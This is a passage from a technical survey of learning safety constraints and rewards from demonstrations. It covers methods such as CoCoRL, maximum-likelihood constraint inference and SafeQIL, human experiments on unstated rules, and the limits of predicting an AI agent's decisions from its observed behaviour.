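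We can sometimes prove that a route is forbidden to the courier if we know what she cares about, even if we don't know how much. Suppose she cares only about time and about passing a park, which is worth *s* minutes to her, where *s* can be any number, positive or negative. On Monday, a route over a bridge would save her 3 minutes but miss the park, which her own route passes, for a gain of 3 − *s*. On Tuesday, the bridge route would save 3 minutes and pass the park, which her own route misses, for a gain of 3 + *s*. She avoids the bridge both times. If the bridge route were permitted, *s* would have to be at least 3 to explain Monday's choice and at most −3 to explain Tuesday's. No value satisfies both, so the two choices together show that the route is forbidden, though neither would alone.

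*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) turns this reasoning into a general method. Its program treats the weights in the demonstrator's reward as unknowns alongside the constraint. It tests each state as the earlier integer program tests each cell, but it certifies a state as unsafe only if the state is unsafe under every combination of weights and constraint that explains the demonstrations. A matching test certifies states as safe.

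How much can be certified depends less on the number of unknown weights than on the behaviour they allow. Chou and colleagues give an example with two demonstrations around a box-shaped obstacle. When two weights are unknown and lie between −5 and 5, their method certifies nothing, because the weights could be negative. Negative weights describe someone who wants to take the longest path, and such a person might make the same detours with no obstacle there. When 20 weights are unknown but lie between 0.001 and 5, so that all of them penalise movement, the method certifies the whole obstacle as unsafe and everything else as safe.

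In a larger test, a simulated drone flew between buildings under limits on its position, tilt, rotation and controls. The researchers inferred 23 unknown numbers describing these limits from six flights, knowing only that each of the six reward weights was between 0.01 and 3. Their method did better overall than an earlier one that was given the exact weights. But the earlier method had trouble generating useful alternative flights, so the comparison doesn't show that uncertainty about the reward is harmless. Chou and colleagues point out that this uncertainty can only reduce what we can certify.

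The guarantee requires that the form of the constraint is known and that no small change would improve a demonstration. It doesn't cover people whose demonstrations could be improved this way, though the certified regions were usually still correct in the experiment with human demonstrators.

### Where the reward bounds come from

We can't get the bounds by applying ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to the same delivery, because that method assumes every route was open. It therefore concludes that the courier values the 15-minute route at least as much as the 10-minute one. This means the 10-minute route can't have a positive gain, so we can't use the method to detect a prohibition.

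The bounds must come from tasks where the constraint is absent or known. Suppose the company's rules don't apply on the courier's day off, and she takes the 10-minute route even when roadworks add 2 minutes to it. Without roadworks, that route must be worth at least 2 minutes more to her than the 15-minute route. If she avoids it at work, we can certify that it is forbidden there, provided that her preferences are the same on both days. They might not be, for example if a heavy load of parcels makes her less willing to climb hills.

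A known constraint can still widen the bounds. If we know about Mara's 75% limit, her behaviour shows only that she prefers home by at least 1.10 points. She would use her full allowance whether the difference were 2 points or 200. If we don't know about the limit, we wrongly conclude that the difference is exactly 1.10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the general result. A constraint is *active* if the demonstrator's behaviour is exactly at its limit. If a reward explains her behaviour, it still does after we add any positive multiple of an active constraint's cost function. This ambiguity is in addition to that from potential shaping. Inactive constraints add no ambiguity, so the best tasks for bounding a reward are those where the demonstrator has no wish to exceed the limits.

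The researchers tested the effect on a grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas, which the demonstrator could visit only rarely. They used the demonstrator's exact behaviour, so there was no sampling error. They inferred rewards with and without taking the limits on visits into account, and measured how far a policy trained on each reward fell short of the best policy.

| Method | Cells that may have a reward | Loss with the limits in force | Loss after removing the limits |
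|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the known limits | 20 edge cells | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Uses the known limits | All 36 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limits | 20 edge cells | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits | All 36 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Of the two methods that ignored the limits, the more flexible one did better while the limits were in force and worse after the researchers removed them. It had a separate reward for every cell, so it could represent the limits more accurately as low rewards, and those low rewards remained after the limits were gone.

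Errors in the reward also carry over into the constraints we infer from it. Zhang and colleagues repeated their robot experiments with a neural network in place of the true reward. Violations by the trained robots rose in all five tasks, for example from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps for the ant with limited joint speeds. The network had learned from true reward values, which an observer inferring the reward from behaviour wouldn't have. The method relies on knowing which small changes would raise the reward, and a network can get this wrong even if it predicts reward values well. Training the network to also match the effects of small changes reduced violations in every task, but this requires even more knowledge of the true reward.

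### Mixtures of safe policies

Certifying safety requires knowing much less about what people want. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL). Its demonstrators have different unknown rewards but obey the same safety constraints, and they don't have to act optimally.

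Each constraint limits the expected total of some quantity, such as time spent speeding. If two policies stay within the limit, so does a mixture that picks one of them at random before each trip, because its expected total is a weighted average of theirs. The safe policies therefore form a convex set. CoCoRL describes each policy by its expected totals of known features and certifies every policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrators' totals, a region called the *convex hull* of the demonstrations.

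Suppose Anna speeds 20% of the time and never drives too close to other cars. Ben never speeds and drives too close 20% of the time. Carla does neither.

| Policy | Speeding | Too close | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Anna, half Ben | 10% | 10% | Certified safe |
| Quarter Anna, quarter Ben, half Carla | 5% | 5% | Certified safe |
| No mixture of the three | 15% | 15% | Unresolved |

The last policy would be safe if the rules limited each habit to 20%, but unsafe if they limited the two combined to 20%. All three drivers comply with either rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that nothing outside the hull can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions, because the true limits might match the hull exactly.

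Without Carla, even the second policy would be unresolved, although it involves less speeding than Anna's and less close driving than Ben's. CoCoRL doesn't assume that less speeding is always acceptable. Adding that assumption would enlarge the certified region.

A mixture of policies follows one of them each time, rather than a path halfway between them. If one driver passes a tree on the left and another passes it on the right, the mixture passes it on the left on some trips and on the right on others, and never hits the tree. But the features have to capture whatever the rules restrict. If they record only speed, a policy that drives into the tree may have the same features as a safe one.

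CoCoRL can also certify that some policies are unsafe, if we restrict the rewards. Suppose a road has rules about average speed, and one driver averages 60 km/h and another 120. Assume that each driver's reward rises or falls in proportion to average speed. The faster driver could have averaged 60, so he must like speed, and he would have gone above 120 if he could. By the same reasoning, the slower driver would have gone below 60 if he could. Averages above 120 and below 60 are therefore forbidden, and everything in between is safe. This conclusion depends on the assumption about rewards. If the faster driver likes driving at exactly 120, we can't infer from his choice whether higher speeds are allowed.

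### Why a learned reward can be unsafe

Lindner and colleagues give two results against the seemingly simpler approach of learning an ordinary reward from safe demonstrations and hoping that it leads to safe behaviour.

Suppose a courier can use a north or a south bridge, and the rules allow her to use each for at most half of her trips, so she has to split them evenly. Under exact optimisation, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning must give both bridges the same reward, since otherwise she would do better by always using one. But under any reward that explains her behaviour, a robot could also always use the north bridge, which would be optimal for the robot and against the rules.

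The problem is less serious for noisy models. Under the entropy-regularised model, each reward has only one optimal policy, so a robot that follows the same model would split its trips evenly too, as long as nothing else changes.

The other result is that a single penalty cannot always represent the rules for everyone. Suppose one courier values the bridges equally, another gets 1 point more from the south bridge, and both have to split their trips evenly. The first courier is indifferent between the bridges only if the penalties on them are equal, and the second only if the penalty on the south bridge is 1 point higher. No single penalty does both, even though we know both rewards. A large enough penalty would enforce an outright ban for both couriers, so the difficulty comes from limits that allow some use but not too much.

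### How many demonstrations the hull requires

A small hull is safe but may exclude the best safe policies. Lindner and colleagues show that CoCoRL eventually finds a policy as good as the best safe one if the demonstrators are optimal, their rewards are weighted sums of the known features, and the new task's reward comes from the same distribution as theirs. The best safe policy is then at a corner of the true safe set, and CoCoRL finds it once a demonstrator with a similar enough goal has shown that corner.

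If the safe set has *N* corners, the chance of any loss is at most *δ* after

log(*δ*/*N*) / log(1 − *δ*/*N*)

demonstrations. For four corners and a 5% chance of loss, this is 349. The formula allows for the least favourable distribution of goals, and if all four corners were equally common, 11 would be enough. But the number of corners can grow very quickly. With 10 features and 20 constraints, it is on the order of 3 million.

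For noisy demonstrators, the corresponding bound is too loose to be useful. With four features, four corners, a discount factor of 0.9 and a rationality parameter of 1, it requires about 10¹⁸ demonstrations. The proof also uses only demonstrators who land exactly on a corner, which almost never happens if they choose at random from a continuous range of policies. Landing close to a corner is nearly as good, so the loss should still shrink towards zero.

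If we estimate each demonstrator's averages from a few trips, the hull may extend slightly beyond the safe set. One remedy is to certify only policies that lie in the hull for every plausible value of the averages. With too little data, there may be no such policies.

### Tests on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on visits to 10 of the cells. CoCoRL always found safe policies, including when the researchers moved the goals or changed how reliably the actions worked. They compared it with three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, none of which learned safe policies, even though one was given the demonstrators' true rewards.

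A much simpler method, which stored the demonstrated policies and used whichever earned the most reward in the new task, did as well as CoCoRL until the environment changed. When rewards are weighted sums of the features, the best policy in the hull is always at a corner, and every corner is a demonstrated policy, so mixing policies can't earn more reward. CoCoRL did better after the change because it turns the hull into limits on the features, which still apply when the old policies have different effects.

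In a driving simulator, CoCoRL learned from cars that turned left or right at a four-way intersection and was then tested on going straight. Choosing among the demonstrated policies did much worse in this test, because none of them went straight. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the hull was small, the computer occasionally couldn't find a policy inside it, and the car waited before the intersection instead. Every policy it did find inside the hull was safe. Cars trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but often drove too fast or too close to others.

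This task was easier because CoCoRL was given the four features that the limits could concern: speeding, driving too close, collisions and leaving the road. It would have needed more demonstrations, and more varied ones, to also learn that turning left or going straight was allowed. The limits allowed collisions in up to 5% of time steps, so "safe" has a narrow meaning here. CoCoRL can certify that a policy stays within the limits its demonstrators obeyed, but those limits may be looser than we would want.

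## Actions never demonstrated but safe

Suppose the rules allow the courier's 20-minute route, but she has always taken the 15-minute one. Any explanation of her trips that permits the 20-minute route fits just as well if we add a ban on that route, because the routes she used are still open and closing one she didn't choose can't make her choices any worse. The 20-minute route is therefore unresolved. The same argument applies to every action that no demonstrator has used, so without further assumptions we can never certify an unused action as safe.

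We can tell that an action is safe without seeing it demonstrated if we know what form the rules take. In the previous section, the drivers' demonstrations showed that mixtures of their policies were safe because the rules limited averages. Similarly, if a robot's only rule is a limit on steepness, one demonstrated climb up a 10% slope shows that every gentler slope is also safe.

### Why safe actions go unseen

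Many safe actions never appear in a record, and often more of the same demonstrations would not reveal them.

| Why the courier never uses a permitted route | Would more of the same deliveries show that it is permitted? | What could show it |
|---|---|---|
| Another permitted route is faster | No | A delivery on which this route is the fastest |
| It is one of many equally good routes | Yes, eventually | More deliveries |
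| She has never thought of it | No | Pointing it out to her |
| It leads to a district without customers | No | A customer in that district |

If the demonstrator has never thought of a route faster than her own, an observer may certify that route as forbidden.

If each demonstration independently uses an action with probability *p*, the chance that *n* demonstrations all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose 50 routes are equally good and the courier picks one at random for each delivery, so she uses each route 2% of the time. The chance that 100 deliveries all miss a given route is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. On average, 6.6 of the 50 routes go unseen, although all of them are permitted. It takes 194 deliveries to bring that average below one.

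Real deliveries are rarely independent. If the courier picks a route on Monday and keeps to it all week, 100 deliveries may contain only 20 separate choices, and each route then has a 67% chance of never appearing in the data.

### The constraints that make the record most probable

If a demonstrator chooses with some randomness, the absence of an action is evidence that it is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this evidence to rank possible constraints. They assume that the reward is known, that actions have predictable effects, and that the demonstrator takes each permitted path with probability

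exp(reward of the path) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of exp(reward) over all permitted paths. A ban removes paths from this sum, which makes every remaining path more probable. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the paths the demonstrator would most often have taken, without removing any she did take.

Suppose three routes are equally good and the courier takes the first one on every trip.

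| Forbidden routes | Probability of two trips on the first route | Probability of ten trips on the first route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/9 | 1/59,049 |
| One of the other two | 1/4 | 1/1,024 |
| Both of the others | 1 | 1 |

Even after a single trip, the constraint that fits best forbids both unused routes. Scobee and Sastry point out that whenever any set of states and actions may be forbidden, the most likely constraint forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do.

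We can counteract this with a prior belief that prohibitions are rare. Suppose each of the two unused routes has an independent 10% chance of being forbidden. Before any trips, there is an 81% chance that neither is forbidden, a 9% chance for each route that it alone is forbidden, and a 1% chance that both are. After two trips, we multiply these by the probabilities in the table to get 0.09 for no ban, 0.0225 for each of the two single bans, and 0.01 for both, which add up to 0.145. The chance that a given unused route is forbidden is then (0.0225 + 0.01)/0.145, or 22%, and it rises to 99% after ten trips.

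This conclusion assumes that she makes a fresh random choice for every trip. A courier who picked her first route at random and then kept to it out of habit would make the same ten trips even if all three routes were open. If we give such a habit a prior probability of 10%, the chance that a given unused route is forbidden falls from 99% to 32%. Watching her longer hardly changes this figure, because a courier with a habit reveals nothing new after her first trip.

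### When to stop adding prohibitions

Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time instead of using a prior of this kind. Each ban covers a single state, action or feature. At each step they choose the ban that removes the most probability, and they stop when the next one would improve the fit too little. This is much easier than searching all combinations, and they prove that the chosen bans together remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size. They also mention that one could avoid banning everything by considering only a list of plausible constraints or by penalising large ones.

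They measure fit with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the model's predicted frequency for each path matches the record and grows as the two diverge. In their experiments, a new ban has to reduce the divergence by more than 0.1. If the current model predicts that a share *p* of trips will use the banned item, the ban reduces the divergence by −log(1 − *p*). A reduction of 0.1 corresponds to a share of about 9.5%, so the method in effect forbids anything that the demonstrators never use but that the model predicts in more than about 9.5% of trips.

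The method can't detect a ban on an action people would rarely take anyway. In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, it found several of the true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so the demonstrations would rarely have included that move even without the ban.

The method also forbids safe actions that are missing from the demonstrations by chance. If a permitted square appears in just under 10% of trips, there is a 37% chance that ten demonstrations all miss it, but only about a 0.005% chance that 100 do. Scobee and Sastry found that false prohibitions became less common with more demonstrations and more common with a lower threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely, but many of its prohibitions were false.

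They chose this measure of fit because, unlike the probability of the whole record, it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations. But this means the stopping rule doesn't account for how strong the evidence is. In the example with three routes, the rule would forbid both unused routes after one trip, because the model predicts that each will be used in a third of trips.

The researchers also tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle. They divided the floor into squares one foot wide and first inferred a reward from walks across the empty floor. The method correctly found an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the obstacle's squares and marked three clear squares as forbidden. With a lower threshold, it would have found more of the obstacle but might also have marked more clear squares as forbidden.

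The method can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one of the 16 volunteers had stepped on the edge of the obstacle, the method could not have marked that square as forbidden, even if the other 15 had avoided it.

### Three closure rules

Many methods settle unresolved actions with a closure rule, though it is often not called that. Suppose the courier cares only about time and we have certified that the 10-minute and 12-minute routes are forbidden. The 20-minute route is still unresolved.

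| Closure rule | Status of the 20-minute route | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid the rest | Forbidden | Giving up a safe route |
| Permit the rest | Permitted | Breaking a rule |
| Leave it open | Unresolved | None, but no answer either |

Forbidding or permitting the other routes makes no difference while the 15-minute route is available. If a landslide closes it, a robot that forbids the others can't deliver at all, and one that permits them takes the 20-minute route, which may be against the rules.

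The learner in Scheutz and Little's *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* treats every action it hasn't observed in a state as forbidden there, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary. If it has seen only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory. After watching our courier, it would conclude that she must take the 15-minute route. If it then saw another courier take the 20-minute route, it would conclude that both routes are permitted and neither is obligatory.

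Under this convention, a learner only repeats what it has seen in each state, so it breaks no rules, even while it is still learning, as long as the demonstrators follow the rules and actions always have the same effects. Scheutz and Little's learner committed no violations in a simulated supermarket, where shoppers have to fetch a basket, find food and pay. They acknowledge that the inferred rules may not be the real ones, since an action that looks obligatory may just be the best one available, and an action that looks forbidden may just be worse than the alternatives.

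By convention, the feasible cost set penalises as few actions as possible and permits the rest. This keeps more options open for new tasks and avoids prohibitions that the evidence doesn't require. But a short list of prohibitions is not more likely to be correct just because it is short. A building may have dozens of rules that a visitor never has any reason to break, and watching the visitor would not reveal them.

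The demonstrations can't show which convention is right, because every convention fits them. An analyst who uses a convention should therefore report which prohibitions come from the evidence and which from the closure rule.

### Which rule people infer

People face the same problem when they learn rules. A child told not to play in the living room has to work out whether she may play in the kitchen. Philosophers use *natural liberty* for the principle that anything not forbidden is permitted, and *residual prohibition* for the principle that anything not permitted is forbidden.

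*Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) reports experiments on which of these principles adults infer. In one, participants learned two rules about where mice on a farm may go. Some learned that mice may enter the red barn and the yellow barn, and others that mice may enter neither. The researchers then asked about the green barn, which the rules didn't mention. Participants who had learned permissions tended to think the green barn was forbidden, while those who had learned prohibitions tended to think it was permitted.

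*Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 80 adults, who rated from 1 to 6 how permissible it was to visit the green barn. It tested another 40 adults on rules about what mice must do.

| Rules that participants learned | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may visit the red and yellow barns | 1.93 | 5.02 |
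| Mice must not visit the red and yellow barns | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Mice must visit the red and yellow barns | 4.02 | 2.68 |

After learning obligations, adults leaned towards natural liberty, although their ratings of permissibility were not reliably above the midpoint of 3.5.

When Nichols and Gaus gave people one permission and one prohibition, they still tended to infer natural liberty. The tendency was weaker if the new action could cause harm, so people don't apply the same closure rule everywhere.

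The effect of permissions was less consistent in the researchers' earlier work. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) describes two studies in which people who had learned prohibitions inferred natural liberty, but the answers of people who had learned permissions did not differ reliably from chance. In a further study with 93 participants, the difference between the two groups was large.

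Young children are more restrictive than adults. Stegall and colleagues asked children aged four to six whether it was okay for a mouse to enter the green barn. Of the children who had learned which barns mice have to enter, 23 out of 33 said no, whereas adults tended to say yes. A larger follow-up, *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), found that children who had learned prohibitions were also restrictive about new actions until age five.

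Nichols and Gaus attribute the adults' answers to what people expect of a teacher. A helpful teacher who knows the rules wouldn't list two permitted barns if all were permitted, or two forbidden barns if all were forbidden. Some participants in the 2017 studies gave this reason themselves. One assumed that the rules would have included the green barn if mice had to stay out of it.

This reasoning doesn't apply to most demonstrations. A courier on her rounds isn't choosing routes to teach anyone the rules, so if she never takes the 20-minute route, that is much weaker evidence that it's forbidden than if a teacher had left it out. If we treated each trip as a permission from a helpful teacher, we would forbid nearly everything she hadn't done. The inference is more reasonable if she knows that a robot is learning from her and picks her routes to show it everything it may do.

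Gaus and Nichols also argue that natural liberty is better for societies because it lets people explore the new circumstances that keep arising. The same applies to a robot in a changing environment, which will often meet situations where no demonstrated action is useful. But their argument is about which rules a society should adopt, so we can't use it to infer which rules a particular courier is following.

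### Demonstrations of many tasks

Even without a closure rule, demonstrations of other tasks can show that an action is safe. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) assume that each task has its own known reward but that all tasks share the same safety constraint. For example, a kitchen robot shouldn't break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

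Their method alternates between training policies and updating the constraint, as usual, but it trains a separate policy for each task and looks for a single constraint that penalises all of these policies as much as possible compared with the demonstrators. The resulting constraint forbids high-reward behaviour that the demonstrators avoided.

Inferring constraints from demonstrations of only one task can forbid many safe states. Developers often add some randomness to the policies they train, so the learner may occasionally visit every state it can reach. The constraint that best separates it from the demonstrator then forbids every state the demonstrator didn't visit. Using several tasks helps because a state the demonstrator doesn't visit in one task may be on its path in another. If a fifth of tasks pass through a permitted state, one task has an 80% chance of missing it, but ten independent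 tasks have an 11% chance of all missing it.

Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall violated the constraint. In the ten tasks, the robot had to walk from the left side of the maze to different squares on the right. The researchers trained neural networks on demonstrations of these tasks and compared the walls the networks inferred.

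| How the researchers used the demonstrations | Inferred walls |
|---|---|
| One task | False walls that would block more than half of the tasks |
| Ten networks, one per task, with their answers averaged | Did not match the maze |
| Ten networks, forbidding whatever any of them forbids | Did not match the maze |
| One network trained on all ten tasks | Approximately correct |

Safe actions that were never demonstrated can cause errors when networks trained on separate tasks are combined. If there are ten tasks with one network each, and only one task's path crosses a permitted square, the other nine networks may learn to classify that square as forbidden. The combined result then treats the square as a wall, whether it uses the average output or the strictest one. A single network trained on all ten tasks has the demonstration that crosses the square in its training data.

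A simpler form of constraint can also prevent false prohibitions. In two other experiments, the researchers assumed the constraint was a linear function of the robot's speed or position. One task was then enough to recover it, because a straight boundary can't curve to exclude every place the demonstrator didn't visit. When they added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the method no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but the trained robot was as safe as the demonstrators and earned more reward.

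Kim and colleagues also ask when demonstrations would identify the constraint completely. In their analysis, this requires as many optimal policies as there are state-action pairs. The constraint must keep each of these policies from earning more reward, and none of them may be a mixture of the others. A grid with 100 squares and four moves would need 400 such policies.

They consider this too demanding, and instead offer a guarantee for new tasks that come from the same source as the demonstrated ones. With enough tasks, a robot trained under the learned constraint is nearly as safe as the demonstrators on average and earns nearly as much reward. The number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The guarantee implies that districts the courier has never had a reason to visit will rarely matter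 if future deliveries resemble past ones, but it doesn't cover those districts themselves.

They also criticise certifying only mixtures of demonstrated policies, because a robot that replays old behaviour may do very badly on a new task. This is a fair warning about small sets of demonstrations, but mixtures aren't always so restrictive, as the earlier test of driving straight across an intersection showed.

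### Scoring unfamiliar states

A learner can also avoid unfamiliar states without banning them. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) introduce SafeQIL, which gives such states lower scores. They designed it partly in response to an earlier method that rates how safe each step looks and multiplies the ratings. Under that method, a sequence of 50 steps rated 0.98 each scores only 0.36, and a single unfamiliar step can make the whole sequence look unsafe.

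SafeQIL trains a classifier to estimate the probability *φ* that a state comes from the demonstrations rather than from the learner's own attempts. It then scores each step roughly as

*φ* × task reward + (1 − *φ*) × log *φ*.

The logarithm is zero when *φ* is 1 and becomes more negative as *φ* falls, so it acts as a penalty for unfamiliar states. For a step with a task reward of 1, the scores are:

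| Probability that the state was demonstrated, *φ* | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | −1.97 |
| 0.01 | −4.55 |

The method also discourages high Q-values in unfamiliar states. For each one, it finds the most similar demonstrated state and penalises any Q-value above that of the action demonstrated there. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest cosine similarity, but the text makes clear that the most similar state is meant.) This stops the learner from entering unfamiliar states just because it predicts a large reward there, though it can still pass through one to return to a familiar state.

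SafeQIL's classifier measures how familiar a state is, so it gives a safe state that nobody demonstrated the same low score as a dangerous one. SafeQIL is therefore a milder version of forbidding everything that was not demonstrated.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested it on four simulated robot tasks, with 40 human demonstrations of each. They compared it with VICRL, which infers an explicit constraint, and with ordinary reinforcement learning that ignores safety. Each cell in the table gives the average reward, then the average cost of safety violations.

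| Task | SafeQIL | VICRL | Ignoring safety | Human demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circling within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Pressing buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Pushing an object | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

Compared with ignoring safety, SafeQIL reduced violations by 30% in the first task and by more than 75% in the other three. VICRL, which infers constraints, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently has lower costs than such methods. SafeQIL's advantage over VICRL in the last two tasks is that it lost less reward, though its reward was still negative. The human demonstrators never violated a constraint and earned more reward than SafeQIL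 in every task but one, which shows that much better safe behaviour was possible.

The penalty for unfamiliar states contributes to safety. When the researchers removed it in the first task, the cost rose from 34 to 45, close to the 49 of a learner that ignores safety. The learner also has to learn from the demonstrations what to do instead. Without the part of the training that raises the value of demonstrated actions, the cost fell to 8 but the reward fell to −3.7.

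In two of the tasks, nearly all the methods generally did worse when given two, four or eight times as many demonstrations, even though more demonstrations should reveal more safe states. With twice as many demonstrations of reaching goals, SafeQIL's average cost fell slightly, from 34 to 30, but its reward fell from 5.3 to 3.2 and its costs varied more between runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human demonstrator's strategy drifted over several days of recording, so the larger sets contained different actions in very similar situations.

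If they are right, the problem is in how the methods use the data. A demonstrator who follows the rules and takes two different actions in the same situation shows that both are permitted. The drift would therefore help an observer who wants to certify actions as safe, although it hinders an algorithm meant to learn a single way of doing the task.

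## Predicting and acting before the ambiguity is resolved

An observer who can't work out what someone wants can still predict what she will do if every reward in the feasible set leads to the same prediction.

### Predictions that every reward shares

Suppose again that Mara washes up on 80% of evenings and follows the entropy-regularised model with a noise level of 1. One reward that fits gives her a comfort of *c* = 3 and an effort of *e* = 1.31. Another gives her *c* = 0 and *e* = −1.39, meaning she enjoys the scrubbing itself. The table shows how often she would wash up under each reward after a change in the kitchen.

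| Change | *c* = 3, *e* = 1.31 | *c* = 0, *e* = −1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| She gets 1 extra point whenever she washes up | 92% | 92% |
| Washing up takes half as long, which halves *e* | 89% | 67% |
| A flatmate messes up the kitchen half the time | 51% | 80% |

The extra point has the same effect on her behaviour under every reward that fits. Each of these rewards is the logarithm of her action probabilities plus some potential shaping. The extra point doesn't change what her actions lead to, so the shaping still cancels, and we can calculate her new behaviour without knowing the shaping. Her odds of washing up rise from 4:1 to about 10.9:1.

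Halving the effort is different because we don't know how large the effort was. She will wash up more often if it is a chore, but less often if she enjoys it, because there is now less to enjoy.

*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which changes allow a unique prediction. Adding known amounts to the rewards allows one, as earlier economists had shown, and so does removing an action. Percentage changes to the rewards generally don't, unless they apply to every reward equally. Changing the effects of actions, or replacing one group's rewards with another's, generally doesn't either.

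We have to know the added amount in the right units. A point in the kitchen example is defined relative to the noise in Mara's choices. If her landlord pays her €5 each time she washes up, we can't predict her response until we know how many points €5 is worth to her.

Predictions can also differ in direction in real applications. Kalouptsidi and colleagues re-examined a model of American farmland in which owners decide whether to plant crops. An earlier study set some of the costs of changing land use to zero because there was little guidance on their size. Resale prices for farmland suggested this was wrong. The original and corrected models predict the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predict responses in different directions to a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertiliser tax might cause.

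Even if we can predict someone's behaviour with certainty, we may not know whether they will be better off. Suppose every reward in the kitchen doubled. Mara's odds of washing up would become 16 to 1 under every reward function that fits her choices, so she would do it on 94% of evenings whether she likes her evenings at home or finds all of them unpleasant. The change would make her happier in the first case and more miserable in the second.

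When the feasible rewards give different predictions, we can still report the range of predictions. If *c* is between 0 and 3, halving the effort leaves Mara washing up on 67% to 89% of evenings. If we also assume that washing up is a chore, the lower end rises to 80%, so this mild assumption is enough to show that she won't wash up less often than before.

In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) compute such ranges for much larger problems by finding the lowest and highest values of the quantity of interest over all rewards that fit the data and the analyst's assumptions. They applied this method to an earlier study of three export subsidies, which had found that subsidising firms' export revenue gave the highest net return and subsidising the cost of starting to export gave the lowest. This ranking holds under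 weaker assumptions than the earlier study made, provided that what a firm recovers when it stops exporting doesn't vary with its circumstances. Without that assumption, subsidising the cost of starting could give the highest return.

### When the agent's world model is unknown

These predictions assume that the observer and the demonstrator agree about what each action leads to, but an AI system may have learned something different. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an observer who can see the outcome the system tries to maximise, scored from 0 to 1, but not the system's *world model*, which determines what it expects to happen in new conditions. They assume that the system chooses the action with the highest expected score under its world model, and that this model is *grounded*, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects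 of every action in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Its patients will now also take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. The observer has records of both treatments from before the drug. Per 100 patients, they show:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
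| Good blood pressure, recovered | 20 | 40 |
| Good blood pressure, did not recover | 20 | 0 |
| Poor blood pressure | 60 | 60 |
| Would recover if all had good blood pressure | 20 to 80 | 40 to 100 |

As with the silent people in the poll, anywhere from none to all of the 60 patients with poor blood pressure might have recovered if it had been good.

The *preference gap* is how much better the AI expects one treatment to do than the other. For B over A, it could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit all the records. In one, B would cure 80% of patients taking the drug and A 20%. In the other, B would cure 40% and A 80%. An AI with the second model would switch to A, even though B had cured more patients in the records.

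An AI is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision and *strongly predictable* if she can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, these are the same. Let *p* be the share of patients on a treatment who already have good blood pressure, and *y* the share of those patients who recover. The theorem states that the observer can rule out A exactly when

*p*(B) × *y*(B) > *p*(A) × *y*(A) + 1 − *p*(A).

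The left side is B's lowest possible recovery rate, which counts every missing outcome as a failure. The right side is A's highest possible rate, which counts every missing outcome as a success. In the example, the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If 90% of patients already had good blood pressure and the recovery rates among them were unchanged, the two sides would be 0.9 and 0.55, and the AI would have to choose B. The two sides are equal when two thirds of patients already have good blood pressure.

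If the AI also sees each patient's age, the bounds for a given age are wider, because the patients with missing outcomes might all be that age. If the AI knows that blood pressure will change but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the records contain.

Weaker assumptions about the AI also widen the bounds. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the lower bound on the other treatment's advantage were above zero.

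| Assumption about the AI | Lowest gap, B over A | Lowest gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Its model of the old environment is correct | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The probabilities in its model may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
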